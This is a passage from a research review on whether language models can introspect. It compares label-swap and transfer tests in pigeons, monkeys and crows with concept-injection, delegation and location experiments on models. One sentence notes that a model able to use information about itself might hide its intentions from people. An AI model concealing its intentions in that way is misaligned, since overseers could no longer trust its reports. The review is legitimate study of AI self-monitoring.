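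The evidence about internal states comes from the drugged bird's choices, and the exchange between the birds adds little to it. If the drugged bird pecked a wrong letter, the lights dimmed and the sequence started again, so the matching bird never received an incorrect report. The matching bird was doing the letter-matching task it had learned alone, and would have done the same if a machine had shown it the letters.

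Those choices show that some effect of the drug controlled the pecking, and the results with new drugs show that the drugs in each class shared that effect. Neither finding shows whether the bird relied on a private sensation or on something an observer could also have seen. A sedative slows a pigeon's movements, so the bird could have learned to peck D when it was moving slowly.

The letters also kept their meanings through all three phases. Seven months of reward could have created a direct link from the sedated state to the letter D, and a bird with that link would have produced the same results. Lubinski and Thompson had no reason to rule this out, since Skinner considered a report to be a learned link of that kind. Swapping which letter meant "depressant" and which meant "stimulant" would have tested whether the birds could use the drug state under a new rule. Pigeons learn a new rule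 through reward, so the first sessions after the swap would probably have measured how persistent the old habit was, and later sessions how quickly the birds formed a new one.

### Monkeys that declined memory tests

An arbitrary response can also stand for a state of knowledge. *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (Hampton, 2009) reviews the first published study of this kind, in which a dolphin heard a tone and had to press the left paddle if it was 2,100 Hz and the right paddle if it was lower. A third paddle let the dolphin skip the trial and hear an easy tone instead. The dolphin used this paddle mostly for tones at or just below 2,100 Hz, where it also made the most mistakes, so it appeared to know when it was uncertain.

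Hampton's review gives three other explanations for the dolphin's use of the third paddle. The dolphin could have learned that tones near 2,100 Hz rarely earned a reward and avoided them. It could have noticed its own hesitation, which an onlooker could also see. Or it could have pressed the third paddle by default when a tone made neither the left nor the right paddle attractive. This last explanation, response competition, doesn't require the dolphin to have any information about its uncertainty.

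Hampton illustrates the difference between private and public information with two questions. If a colleague asks whether you remember the title of Skinner's first book, you have to search your memory, which nobody else can do for you. If a friend asks whether you could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology, you would judge from your training and experience, and the friend could judge about as well as you. Only the first question involves what is called privileged access in the study of language models.

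Hampton had tried to exclude the public explanations in an earlier experiment, *Rhesus Monkeys Know When They Remember* (2001). A monkey saw an image and, after a delay, usually chose whether to take a test that involved picking the image out from several others. On the remaining trials, the monkey had to take the test. A correct answer earned a preferred food, a wrong answer earned nothing, and declining guaranteed a less attractive food. The monkeys were more accurate when they had chosen to take the test than when they had no choice, so they tended to decline when their memory was poor.

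The monkey decides whether to take the test before the test images appear, when it has no answers to choose from. This rules out response competition and makes hesitation over the answer an unlikely cue. Hampton needed transfer tests to rule out outside cues. In these tests, the experimenter changes the conditions and checks whether the behaviour carries over immediately, before the animal can learn a new rule through reward. On some trials Hampton showed no image, and the monkeys overwhelmingly declined the test. When he lengthened the delay, they declined more often.

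The review compares several experiments in this way. The table gives its verdict on whether each alternative could explain the results.

| Experiment | Outside cues | Animal's own behaviour | Response competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin skips difficult tones | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Apes and monkeys look into tubes before choosing one that may hold food | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible |
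| Monkeys bet on an answer after giving it | Excluded | Possible | Excluded |
| Monkeys accept or decline a memory test before seeing it | Excluded | Unlikely | Excluded |

The betting experiment shows why one control isn't enough. The monkeys learned to bet on perceptual tests and then bet sensibly on memory tests, which rules out any cue specific to the original images. But they took longer over wrong answers in both kinds of test, so a monkey that bet low after every slow answer would have passed the memory tests too.

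Hampton still draws only a tentative conclusion from the 2001 experiment. A monkey might have used its posture or level of arousal to recognise whether it was attentive, and learned to accept tests only when it was. The trials without an image make this less plausible, because the image itself would have to trigger the attentive state. Hampton considers introspection the most likely remaining explanation, but notes that the list of alternatives was not complete. Researchers also disagree about what to call the ability, and according to *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (2024), they still dispute what distinguishes a metacognitive process from an ordinary cognitive one.

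Hampton's transfer tests changed the circumstances that made a monkey's memory strong or weak but kept the responses the same, whereas a label swap changes the responses and keeps the state the same. A monkey with a fixed link from weak memory to the "decline" response would pass all of Hampton's tests and fail a swap, yet most animal researchers would still say that it was monitoring its memory, because it learned the link by earning more food when it declined on a weak memory. When an injected "ocean" vector makes a language model more likely to say "ocean", the link comes from learning to produce text about oceans, which need not have involved reporting on activations. A fixed link between a state and an answer is therefore weaker evidence of self-monitoring in a language model than in Hampton's monkeys.

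### Revealing the rule after the judgement

Neuroscientists made responses arbitrary for a different reason. They wanted to know whether activity in a monkey's brain represented its judgement or the movement it was preparing. If a monkey always looks left to report leftward motion, the judgement and the movement occur together on every trial.

Joshua Gold and Michael Shadlen separated a judgement from the movement that reports it in a 2003 study in which monkeys judged the direction of moving dots. In one version of the task, the monkeys reported the direction by looking at a target on that side. At the end of the viewing period, Gold and Shadlen stimulated the frontal eye field, a brain area that helps control eye movements, which made the monkey's eyes jump. The jump bent toward the target the monkey was going to choose, and bent further when the motion was stronger or had lasted longer.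 The judgement was therefore influencing eye movements while the judgement was still forming.

In the other version, each direction of motion had its own target colour, and the monkeys didn't know during viewing where the coloured targets would appear. The jumps then showed little sign of the coming choice. The monkeys could still judge the motion, so their judgement didn't have to be a plan to move their eyes in a particular direction.

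Later experiments used the same idea for other movements. In *Macaque dorsal premotor cortex exhibits decision-related activity only when specific stimulus–response associations are known* (2019), two monkeys judged which colour was more common in a checkerboard and reached for the target of that colour. The two target locations were fixed within a session, but their colours changed at random from trial to trial. When the checkerboard came first, decision-related activity appeared in the premotor area, which helps prepare reaches, only after the monkeys could see which colour was at each location.

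Making the required movement unpredictable can also change behaviour. In *Decoupling Choice from Motor Response Reduces Choice-History Effects* (2026), two monkeys reported leftward or rightward motion by looking at one of two coloured targets, which appeared at random in three to eight possible places. Their earlier choices influenced the next choice less than in a task where each direction had a fixed eye movement. Part of an apparent bias in judgement may therefore be tied to the movement.

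In all these experiments, subjects learned the location of the answer late, but the colour that stood for it stayed the same. A monkey that had learned to link leftward motion with blue could settle on blue before the targets appeared, then find the blue one. In the checkerboard task, it only had to find the target in the colour it had judged. The designs rule out a direct effect of the judgement on movement, but not on the choice of colour. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' numbered lists of concept words have the same limitation.

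Andreas Nieder, Lysann Wagener and Paul Rinnert closed this gap in a 2020 study of two carrion crows, *A Neural Correlate of Sensory Consciousness in a Corvid Bird*. *Conscious Experience of Stimulus Presence and Absence Is Actively Encoded by Neurons* (Wagener and Nieder, 2023), a reanalysis of the same data, describes the method. The crow held its head still in front of a dark screen. On half the trials, a grey square appeared for 0.3 seconds, sometimes so faint that the crow detected it only about half the time. After 2.5 seconds of darkness, a red or blue square signalled how the crow should answer.

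| | Grey square was present | Grey square was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Red rule | Move the head | Keep still |
| Blue rule | Keep still | Move the head |

The two rules occurred equally often and in an unpredictable order, so the crow could not prepare a movement during the delay. The mapping was therefore completely reversed within a single animal and revealed only after the state to be reported. A crow that moved its head whenever it had seen something would be right on every red trial and wrong on every blue one. A crow that moved whenever it saw red would be right on only half of the trials under each rule.

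The faint squares were equally bright whether or not the crow detected them, so a difference in brain activity between those trials couldn't come from the picture on the screen. Nieder and colleagues recorded from the nidopallium caudolaterale, a region of the bird brain that researchers often compare to the prefrontal cortex. Güntürkün (2021) reports in *The conscious crow* that 262 of the 488 recorded neurons responded selectively in the task. The activity of one group, mostly during the delay, predicted whether the crow would signal "present" or "absent", even when it signalled "present" and there had been no square.

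Güntürkün points out that this activity can't reflect preparation for a movement, and takes the findings as evidence of consciousness in crows, since researchers interpret similar patterns in humans that way. Gutfreund (2024), in *Neuroscience of animal consciousness*, agrees that the late rule separates the perceptual decision from the movement, but argues that an animal could make such a decision without any felt experience. Identical stimuli can also lead to different choices in any decision based on noisy evidence. Gutfreund's objection is sound as far as the design goes, because the arrangement of rules and responses would work the same way if the crow felt nothing.

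Reporting an internal state also differs from reporting a fact about the world. Under the red rule, moving the head can mean either "there was a square" or "I saw a square". On the faint trials the answer depends on the crow's internal state, but so does every answer to a question about something that is no longer visible. Hampton's monkeys come closer to reporting on themselves, because before accepting a test they needed to know whether they remembered the image.

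The crows' training also limits the conclusion. The recordings cover about 41,000 trials, and there are only four combinations of square and rule. A crow could have learned each one separately, so that a trace of the grey square together with a blue light came to mean "keep still". It could then follow the reversal perfectly without any general understanding that the second colour assigns a meaning to its movements. A new pair of rule colours wouldn't settle this unless the crow could learn what they meant without relearning all four combinations.

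### From levers to tokens

A language model can usually follow a new mapping stated in a sentence of its prompt, without months of reward training. An experimenter can therefore test the same model under both mappings without first teaching it to link the state to one of the labels. Training a model to report under a single mapping would create that link, as it does in rats. The experimenter can also give the model a new mapping on every trial, which makes it unlikely that the model has learned each combination of state and rule separately.

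Order effects are also easier to avoid with models. A person who has practised one pairing carries the habit into the next block. A model that starts each trial from a fresh prompt has the same weights and no trace of the previous trial, so the experimenter can run the same trial under both mappings. This advantage disappears if several trials share a conversation, because the earlier answers remain in the model's input.

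A rat may prefer one side of the chamber, but a lever doesn't mean anything to it before training, whereas nearly every token already means something to a language model from its training text. Even if the responses are X and Y, Y is a common abbreviation for "yes". An injection that made the model more inclined to agree might therefore favour Y under both mappings, and the experimenter would count this as a link between the state and the letter. Lubinski and Thompson could label their keys D for depressant and N for no drug because the letters helped only the people reading the paper, but to a language model they would be abbreviations of the answers.

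## Three views of what the test can show about language models

A model passes the test if its answers follow the assigned meanings under both mappings. Some researchers would call a pass about the best evidence that a model's behaviour can provide. Others would reply that a very simple detector could produce the same answers. Researchers also disagree about models that fail, because a model's activations may contain information that its answers don't show.

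People can hold more than one of these views. Shiller, for example, doubts that existing experiments demonstrate introspection, and also thinks that a model able to introspect might never show it in its text. Most of the arguments are about introspection tests in general, and label swapping helps show where they conflict.

### The case for arbitrary responses

Language models learn from a lot of text in which people describe what they think and feel, and further training rewards them for sounding like a helpful conversation partner. We should therefore expect fluent reports of inner states whether or not a model has access to such states. In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova calls this the gaming problem, in which a model can pass a test that relies on particular kinds of verbal response by drawing on patterns in its training text. A model that can't introspect is also unlikely to report this,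 because people seldom write that they can't form attitudes about themselves.

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, calls language models "almost preternaturally ill-suited to trustworthy self reports" and uses a method from animal research to address the problem. The experimenter sets up a task in which information about an internal state is useful, and the model has to express that information through a novel response. The response is still a token, but the experiment defines what it means, so memorized sentences about uncertainty are little help.

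Ackerman is also more interested in whether a model can use information about itself than in whether the model can describe that information. A system that can act on such information might hide its intentions or work around its own ignorance, which matters more for safety than talking about inner states. This kind of test also requires no access to activations, so outside researchers can run it on commercial models.

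No single task can rule out that a model is relying on a stored answer. For example, a model may have learned in training that it is bad at chemistry, and avoid chemistry questions without using any information about its current state. Ackerman replies that models from several developers succeed, and that they do as well on obscure factual questions, for which nobody is likely to have trained them. Memory also becomes a less plausible explanation for success as the tasks become more varied.

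### The Delegate Game

In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model and a fictional teammate try to get as many questions right as possible. For each question, the model can answer or hand the question to the teammate. If the teammate is right 40% of the time, the model should answer when its own chance of being right is above 40% and delegate otherwise.

Ackerman first asked each model all the questions outside the game and recorded its answers. The questions came from GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with short answers. Ackerman also made a short-answer version of GPQA and a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, for four sets in total. The game prompt began with 50 other questions from the same set, the model's earlier answers to them, and a record of which ones the teammate had answered correctly. The prompt didn't show whether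 the model's own answers were correct.

The obvious alternative to introspection is that the model judges the question and not itself. A long question full of symbols looks hard to anyone. Ackerman therefore measured the correlation between the model's decisions and its earlier success after removing whatever the question's topic, length, proportion of non-letter characters and similar features could predict. With a single control variable z, this partial correlation is

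r(x,y | z) = (r_xy − r_xz·r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

If decisions correlated with earlier success at 0.4, and each correlated with question length at 0.5, controlling for length would reduce the 0.4 to 0.2. For models that return token probabilities, Ackerman also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. That estimate should capture signs of difficulty that an experimenter wouldn't think to list.

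Many of the 17 models still showed a relationship, but the largest partial correlation was 0.3, and few showed one on all four question sets. More recent models generally did better, although the newest in the study dates from August 2025.

Earlier success is a crude measure of confidence, since a model can be confidently wrong. Ackerman also used the entropy of the model's earlier answer probabilities:

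H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is zero when all the probability is on one option and highest when the options are equally likely. With entropy in place of earlier success, the partial correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model.

The models made poor use of this information. Surface features often predicted their decisions at least as well, and several models delegated more of the questions with numerical answers even though they were better than average at those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet made its team more accurate than the better member would have been alone, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. Some models rarely delegated, even to a teammate with a perfect record. A strong habit can hide a real signal. *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an interim report on the same research, makes this point about models that delegate too often, and it also applies to label lock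 in a label test.

Ackerman also had to deal with response competition, which Hampton had excluded in monkeys. If no answer is much more likely than the others, the model might output the delegate token by default. In another version of the game, the model first output only its decision, then was shown the question again if it had chosen to answer. The relationship weakened but generally remained in the models tested. This control is less strict than Hampton's, because the model had the question in its input while deciding and might already have been computing an answer.

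The best support for relying on what models do rather than what they say comes from comparing their game decisions with ordinary confidence ratings. Ackerman asked the models how likely they were to get each question right. Their ratings mostly followed the surface features more closely than their game decisions did, and followed entropy less closely. In a simpler game with no teammate, where the model could only answer or pass, its choices depended more on how hard the question looked, so replacing ratings with a choice doesn't alone explain the advantage.

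But the game's responses are not entirely arbitrary. In Ackerman's published examples, Grok 3 delegates by writing T, which is also the first letter of "teammate", and Ackerman describes no version in which the meanings of the answer and delegate tokens are swapped. Training text also contains many examples of people passing hard questions to someone else. The game gives decent evidence that some models' decisions draw on their uncertainty, but it can't show whether uncertainty directly makes the delegate token more likely.

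Ackerman's Second Chance Game comes closer to a reversal. The prompt repeats a question from the earlier test, tells the model that its answer was wrong, and asks for a different one without showing the first answer. A model inclined to answer B has to use that inclination to avoid B, so it would fail if the inclination simply pushed it toward B. Several models changed their answers more often than when the prompt claimed only that the earlier response had been lost, though at best about half as often as they should have. For three OpenAI models, none of the other strategies Ackerman considered, such as choosing at random, could explain the changes on either question set.

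A later game gave a more negative result. In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, Ackerman (2026) had 28 models play a character in a story where people moved objects between containers and walked in and out of a room. The model could ask someone for information, tell someone something, or pass. To show self-knowledge, it had to ask its teammate when its character had left the room while others stayed, and so might have missed a change, and pass when its character already knew. When the models had to act immediately, none did notably better than chance on self-knowledge, although recent ones matched humans at judging what other characters knew. When they could write out their reasoning first, several recent models reached human level on self-knowledge too.

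The story in this game contains all the relevant facts, so the game tests whether a model can work out what "you" would know and provides little evidence about privileged access. It is still useful evidence for Ackerman's approach, because it shows that models trained on many stories about who knows what can fail when they have to act on that knowledge in an unfamiliar way.

### Two conditions that a label swap doesn't test

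In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh and colleagues require both privileged access and second-order computation for introspection in the strong sense. Swapping the labels doesn't establish either.

Privileged access requires the report to depend on something in the activations that nobody could recover from the input alone. Without an injection, the text and the model's weights determine the activations, so anyone with a copy of the model could compute them. The condition therefore makes sense only relative to an observer with limited resources. Singh and colleagues discuss a strict version that requires the model to be more reliable than any method available to an outsider that takes as little computation. Concept injection satisfies their condition by design, but many other tests don't. If the text reveals the answer, a model can work it out from the text and give whichever label is currently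 correct.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence on privileged access mixed. In one experiment it reviews, a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on the first one's behaviour. In another, models judged whether sentences were grammatical, and their judgements tracked their own sentence probabilities no better than they tracked other models' probabilities.

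Second-order computation requires the model to represent its state as a state. A representation of a film review as positive is first-order, because it is about the review. A second-order representation would be about that representation, for instance that it is unusual or that someone has tampered with it. Singh and colleagues point out that a language model uses its activations in every task, and nobody thinks it introspects when it classifies a review. They compare this distinction to the one between ordinary and reflective programs. An ordinary program uses the values in memory, whereas a reflective program can also obtain and act on descriptions of those values.

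They illustrate the problem with a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the norm of the activations passes a threshold. The norm is the length of the activation vector, ‖h‖ = √(h₁² + h₂² + …), and an injection changes it as follows:

‖h + αv‖² = ‖h‖² + 2α(h·v) + α²‖v‖²

If the added vector is as long as the original and at right angles to it, the norm rises by about 41%. The rule could then detect injections reliably without representing them as injections. Similarly, the bimetallic strip in a thermostat bends as the temperature changes, and we can explain how that switches the heating on without describing the strip as representing anything.

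With a small addition, this rule could follow the mapping, so that when the norm passes the threshold, the model would print whichever label currently means "altered". Swapping the labels wouldn't expose the rule, because the model would answer correctly under both mappings, with a large br and no word association.

An advocate of arbitrary responses can reply that the amended rule does more than the original, because it passes a signal about the activations to whatever answer the instructions require, while the original links the signal to one fixed sentence. Singh and colleagues would count some uses of a signal, such as hedging an answer or controlling later processing, as evidence of second-order representation. They would also want the signal to respond to different kinds of abnormality and to distinguish an injection from the high norm that usually accompanies it. A successful swap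 is a small step toward such uses, but choosing between two letters is still far from using the signal to decide whether an answer can be trusted.

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct test for second-order computation. They also note that some philosophers accept weaker accounts of introspection, in which people learn about their own minds by the same kind of inference they use to understand others. So the dispute is partly about which ability researchers are looking for. Ackerman wants to know whether a model can use information about its state, and a well-connected norm detector might qualify.

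Shiller gives another example of a self-report that needs no second-order representation. Suppose we ask a model whether it would pick A (yes) or B (no) on the quiz question "Was Lincoln the 14th American president?" We are asking about the model's behaviour, but it only needs to recall whether he was. Swapping A and B wouldn't change this, since the model could apply the new letters to the same fact.

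Zakharova goes further, arguing that introspection requires a persistent subject as well as self-monitoring, and that current models lack one. Many complex systems monitor themselves and adjust their behaviour, but no one considers them introspective. A label test can't support or refute Zakharova's argument, because no pattern of answers would show whether there is a subject.

### The case against trusting a failure

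*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) uses the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of assuming that a model that fails a test must lack the ability the test is meant to measure. For example, an experimenter can test a model's knowledge of grammar by asking it whether a sentence is grammatical, or by checking whether it gives the sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical version. A model might fail the first test and pass the second because answering an explicit question makes additional demands.

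Arbitrary labels make more demands still. The model has to distinguish the states, keep track of the mapping and select the right label. Suppose it distinguishes the states correctly with probability v and independently applies the mapping correctly with probability q, choosing the opposite label when it gets the mapping wrong. Its chance of a correct answer is

vq + (1 − v)(1 − q)

With v = 0.9 and q = 0.6, the score is 58%. An experimenter who saw only that score might conclude that the model had almost no information about its state, even though most of the errors came from the mapping.

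A model may also have learned to deny the state. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found a stronger signal in a model's later middle layers than in its final output, and suggest three possible reasons, which they did not test. Training on human feedback may penalise claims to unusual abilities. The text used in earlier training may contain few such claims. Or the question may be so unfamiliar that the model defaults to a cautious "no". Macar and colleagues favour the first explanation, and describe the ability to detect injections as "underelicited", meaning that ordinary prompts don't bring out all of it.

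Arbitrary labels could help with trained denial if the model has learned only to avoid certain sentences, because X isn't one of them. But if it has learned to avoid the claim itself, it will avoid whichever label means "altered". A negative bm represents this avoidance in the equation for the label margin. Suppose bm is −4, br is 1 and the other coefficients are zero. When X means "altered", the margin for X is −3 on injected trials and −5 on sham trials, so the model would report an alteration on about 5% of injected trials and under 1% of sham trials. If the program always picked the likelier label, the model would never report an alteration, and the signal would appear only in the margins, which would still differ by 2.

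Shiller gives a reason other than denial why a model might not report its internal states. Language models spend most of their training predicting what people wrote, which gives them little reason to treat "I" in a text as referring to themselves. Shiller compares this to predicting the next message in a Reddit thread where a user is about to describe their own visual imagery, a task in which your own imagery isn't much of a guide. For the same reason, a model might have information about its activations and not use it when predicting the assistant's words.

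DeTure (2026), in *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, makes a similar point with an employee whose company has trained them to deny having opinions about their work. We would trust the employee's reports less, but we wouldn't conclude that they had no opinions. The analogy supports distrusting trained denials but not believing the opposite, because we already know that employees have opinions.

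This view can explain away any failure, so it needs evidence from outside the model's ordinary answers. Ferrara, for example, places the failure between the internal state and the report, because a classifier could read the state from the activations and a specially trained model could report it. Sceptics can question both kinds of evidence. A classifier shows that the information is present, but the rest of the model may not use it. Singh and colleagues argue that training a model to report may install a new mechanism only for reporting. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that their results don't establish second-order monitoring.

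### Where the views part

The easiest of these disputes to settle is whether answers follow the state or the label word, because br and bw measure exactly that. A large br would support Ackerman's approach, but Singh and colleagues could accept that result and still ask what kind of detector produced it.

A failure after the swap is harder to interpret. Someone who trusts the test will suspect that the earlier success was word association, while someone who distrusts failures will suspect that the model couldn't handle the new mapping. Having the model report an obvious fact about the text with the same labels and mapping would help tell these explanations apart. If it fails at that too, its failure on the self-report question is weak evidence about its access to its state.

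To check whether the text gives the answer away, the experimenter needs to compare the model's performance with that of an observer who has only that text.

If the answers switch when the mapping is swapped, and the text doesn't reveal the correct answer, researchers who want a usable signal have most of what they need. Those looking for second-order computation still have to rule out something like the norm rule, for example by raising the norm without injecting a concept, or injecting a concept without raising the norm.

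A model that answers "unaltered" on every trial is the hardest case to interpret from behaviour alone. It may have no information about the injection, or it may have information that never affects its answer. Researchers can look for that information in the activations, but they would still disagree about whether a model has access to something it never reports.

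## Do the answers follow the state or the label word?

Most of the evidence for word association comes from experiments in which "yes" always means that the model has detected something. Injection often makes small open models more likely to answer "yes" even to questions unrelated to injected thoughts.

### "Yes" to questions about sums and a flat Earth

In *Introspection or confusion?*, Godet injected a vector into Mistral Small, an open 22-billion-parameter model, and asked either "Do you detect an injected thought?" or "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" Without the injection, the model answered "No" to both. As Godet increased the injection strength, the margin of "Yes" over "No" rose on both questions. The two margins also varied similarly across layers. Smaller Qwen and Llama models showed the same effect.

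At one intermediate strength, the model said "Yes" to the question about injected thoughts and "No" to the sum. The margins for the two questions had moved together, but one had crossed zero before the other. Anyone who recorded only the answers would have counted this as a success with an unaffected control.

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison in Llama 3.1 8B, with control questions such as "Is the Earth flat?" Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts in the two margins had a correlation of 0.999 and differed by 0.01 on average. The control shift averages about zero across layers because injection shifts answers toward "yes" in the earliest layers and slightly away from it in later ones. The same pattern could explain the near-zero control average in *Introspection Fine-Tuning*, which used the same model.

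Hahami and colleagues' highest detection accuracy, 97%, is less impressive than it sounds because it was measured relative to the model's starting margin of about −4, which favored "no". The average shift at that setting was 3.2, so "no" was still the likelier answer on average.

A similar comparison across 14 open models from five families gave less uniform results. On average, injection shifted the detection question by 0.01 more than the factual questions (95% confidence interval −0.14 to 0.16), but individual models differed a lot. The detection question shifted by 4.1 more in one small Qwen model and by 2.8 less in a larger one. Injection also tended to pull margins toward zero from both sides. Confident "no" answers moved toward "yes", and confident "yes" answers, such as to whether the Earth is round, tended to move toward "no". Much of the apparent agreement may therefore be a loss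 of certainty.

Swapping arbitrary labels wouldn't remove this effect. Suppose a model favours the "unaltered" label by a margin of 4 on sham trials under both mappings, and injection halves every margin. The margin for X is then:

| | X means "altered" | Y means "altered" |
|---|---|---|
| Sham trials | −4 | +4 |
| Injected trials | −2 | +2 |

These four margins give br = 1, bw = 0 and bm = −3. The model has only become less sure of its usual answer, but the positive br looks like a report that follows the assigned meaning, and the negative bm looks like trained denial. A loss of certainty can't move the margin past zero, so if the model favours "altered" on most injected trials under both mappings, something else must be contributing.

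The evidence for a general "yes" effect is weaker in larger models. Lindsey's control in Claude Opus 4.1 showed no increase in "yes" answers, although it counted answers and did not measure the margin between "yes" and "no". Lederman and Mahowald found that injection at intermediate layers of two of the largest open models often made "yes" 10 to 1,000 times more likely relative to "no" on the detection question, but lowered the odds of "yes" on ordinary questions with the answer "no". This is good evidence against a push toward "yes" on every question. But at many injection layers, a third-person version of the detection question was answered "yes" as often as the first-person one, which Lederman and Mahowald interpret as a bias specific to that kind of prompt.

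### Concept words can appear in any open answer

An active vector also makes its concept word more likely, even when the prompt doesn't ask about the concept. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 unrelated yes-or-no questions, the injected concept appeared more often in its answers as the injection strength increased.

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues show that the prompt affects where the injected concept appears in a model's answers. Their models had to say what they saw in an image and, separately, whether they detected an injected thought. The researchers also added to the activations a direction that encourages reports of injections. With a prompt adapted from Lindsey's, "yes" answers rose to 39%, but the model correctly reported the concept as an injected thought on only 2.7% of trials. On 49% of trials, the concept appeared in the model's description of the image.

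With another prompt, the same added direction raised reports of an injection from zero to 80%, and the model correctly identified the thought on 39% of trials. With a third prompt, the model mainly produced false alarms, on up to 83% of trials, and the thoughts it reported included "apple" and "happiness". A model can therefore say "yes" when it doesn't have the right concept, and can also produce the right concept without treating it as an injected thought.

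The tests on 14 open models also checked more directly whether "yes" depends on the injected concept. The question named a concept, and the experimenter injected either that concept or a very different one. If the models were recognising the concept, "yes" should have risen more when the injected concept matched the named one. No model showed a statistically significant difference.

### Removing the vector before the question

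Researchers who find positive results have replied that many of these objections apply to a vector that is still active while the model answers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, for example, removed the vector before asking the question. When they replaced the concept vectors with random noise of the same size, the probability of "yes" barely changed, which makes a purely mechanical disturbance a less likely explanation.

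Removing the vector leaves its effects in the stored activations, however, and doesn't make "yes" a reliable label. When the researchers showed Qwen2.5-Coder-32B a poetic text about salience and then asked about an injected thought, injection lowered the probability of "yes" from a baseline of 47%. The text explaining how a model might detect injections helped Qwen, but it reduced Llama 3.3 70B's detection accuracy from 75% to 38%, below the 50% expected by chance.

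Qwen2.5-Coder-32B did best when asked a vaguer question, whether some concept seemed particularly salient. Its accuracy reached 84%, averaged over injected and sham trials, so it must have been right on at least 68% of the injected trials. A loss of certainty alone can't explain a rate that high. But as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge, a model could answer this question from the lingering effect of the concept, without detecting the interference.

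Their numbered list, which the model sees only after the injection, is better protected against word association. They measured, in bits, how much information the chosen number gave about the injected concept. Perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts would give log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, and the best prompt gave 1.66 bits in the same model. With that prompt, accuracy on the yes-or-no question was at chance. The model could evidently use the stored activations to identify a concept without saying that it had detected one.

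### Asking where the injection was

Asking where the injection happened also avoids a fixed answer word. Godet ran such a test after the negative results with "yes" and "no", and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites it as evidence that detection can succeed without either word.

The model reads five numbered sentences, and the experimenter injects a vector while it processes one of them. The experimenter also prefills the start of the reply with a statement that one sentence contains an injected thought, so the model only has to supply the sentence's number. The experimenter then repeats the trial with the same vector until each of the five sentences has received it once. If the vector always led the model to answer "3", the model would be right once and wrong four times, so neither a preference for one number nor a link between the injected concept and a number can raise accuracy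 above 20%.

Models with about a billion parameters did better than chance, and larger ones generally did better still. Gemma 3 27B reached 98% with the injection at its best layer, though that figure comes from only 50 predictions.

Qwen2.5 14B's choices depended on the question, so the injection is unlikely to make the model choose the altered sentence whatever it is asked. The model chose that sentence 89% of the time when asked about an injected thought and 90% when asked which sentence was most abstract, but only 5% when asked which it preferred and 1% when asked which was most concrete. The vectors ran from specific words to general ones, such as from "dog" to "animal", so they may simply have made the sentence seem more abstract. Sentences that merely look odd can also attract the same answer.

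Hahami and colleagues got similar results with ten sentences in Llama 3.1 8B, where they had found no sign of detection beyond the general shift in "yes" answers. The model chose the right sentence up to 88% of the time, against 10% by chance. They also injected the same vector into two sentences at different strengths, asked which injection was stronger, and then asked again with the strengths swapped. The model was right up to 83% of the time. Swapping the strengths keeps a preference for "1" or "2" from raising the score.

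The same model can fail with "yes" and "no" and succeed with numbers. But the tasks have different requirements, since the location prompt assumes an injection and doesn't let the model deny it. The model succeeded when the injection was in the first few layers, but its accuracy was at or below chance when the injection was in later layers.

Hahami and colleagues also traced how the answer developed across layers in a version with five sentences. They injected the vector at layer 2 and converted the activations at later layers into predictions, which were 28% accurate at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20. The vector apparently doesn't directly promote a number, because accuracy rises over many layers.

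### Ten positions with shuffled labels

In both location tests, the third sentence always has the number 3. A model could rely on a fixed link between a place in the list and its usual number, and the designs above would count those answers as correct. Zou and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the labels of ten candidate tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with the labels in order and with them shuffled.

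| Model and trial type | Digits | Letters | Number words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, injected | 48 → 44 | 62 → 49 | 65 → 58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, injected | 72 → 36 | 46 → 30 | 55 → 27 |
| Gemma 3 12B, injected | 84 → 62 | 70 → 58 | 82 → 39 |
| Qwen3 4B, sham | 97 → 90 | 93 → 93 | 90 → 73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, sham | 70 → 13 | 97 → 77 | 93 → 27 |
| Gemma 3 12B, sham | 93 → 90 | 100 → 97 | 97 → 50 |

On injected trials, all three models' accuracy stayed well above the 10% expected from guessing among the positions, whichever labels they had to use. Qwen's accuracy fell only a little when the digits were out of order, so it can't have relied much on the digits' usual positions.

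The sham trials are less reassuring. Each figure comes from only 30 prompts, but Llama's drop from 21 correct answers to 4 when the digits were shuffled is too large to be due to chance. When the labels became harder to use, Llama kept choosing positions and largely stopped answering "none".

The scores on injected trials also come from favourable conditions. Zou and colleagues searched each model's vocabulary for concepts that the model located well, kept the best 300, and chose the layer and strength that gave the highest accuracy. They tested on new candidate tokens, so the screening can't explain the results, but accuracy would probably be lower for an arbitrary concept.

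When the concept word itself replaced a candidate token, without any injection, the models chose that position on at most 11% of trials, so they were not just looking for an out-of-place word. The size of the disturbance isn't enough to explain the answers either. Random vectors of the same size as the concept vectors gave an accuracy of 0% in Gemma, 1% in Qwen and 7% in Llama, and produced no more reports of a change than sham trials did.

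### What gate and router heads say about a direct push

Zou and colleagues also looked for the attention heads that produce each model's answer. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and each of the three models has between 768 and 1,152 of them. They ran the same prompt with and without an injection, and replaced the output of selected heads in one run with the same heads' output from the other.

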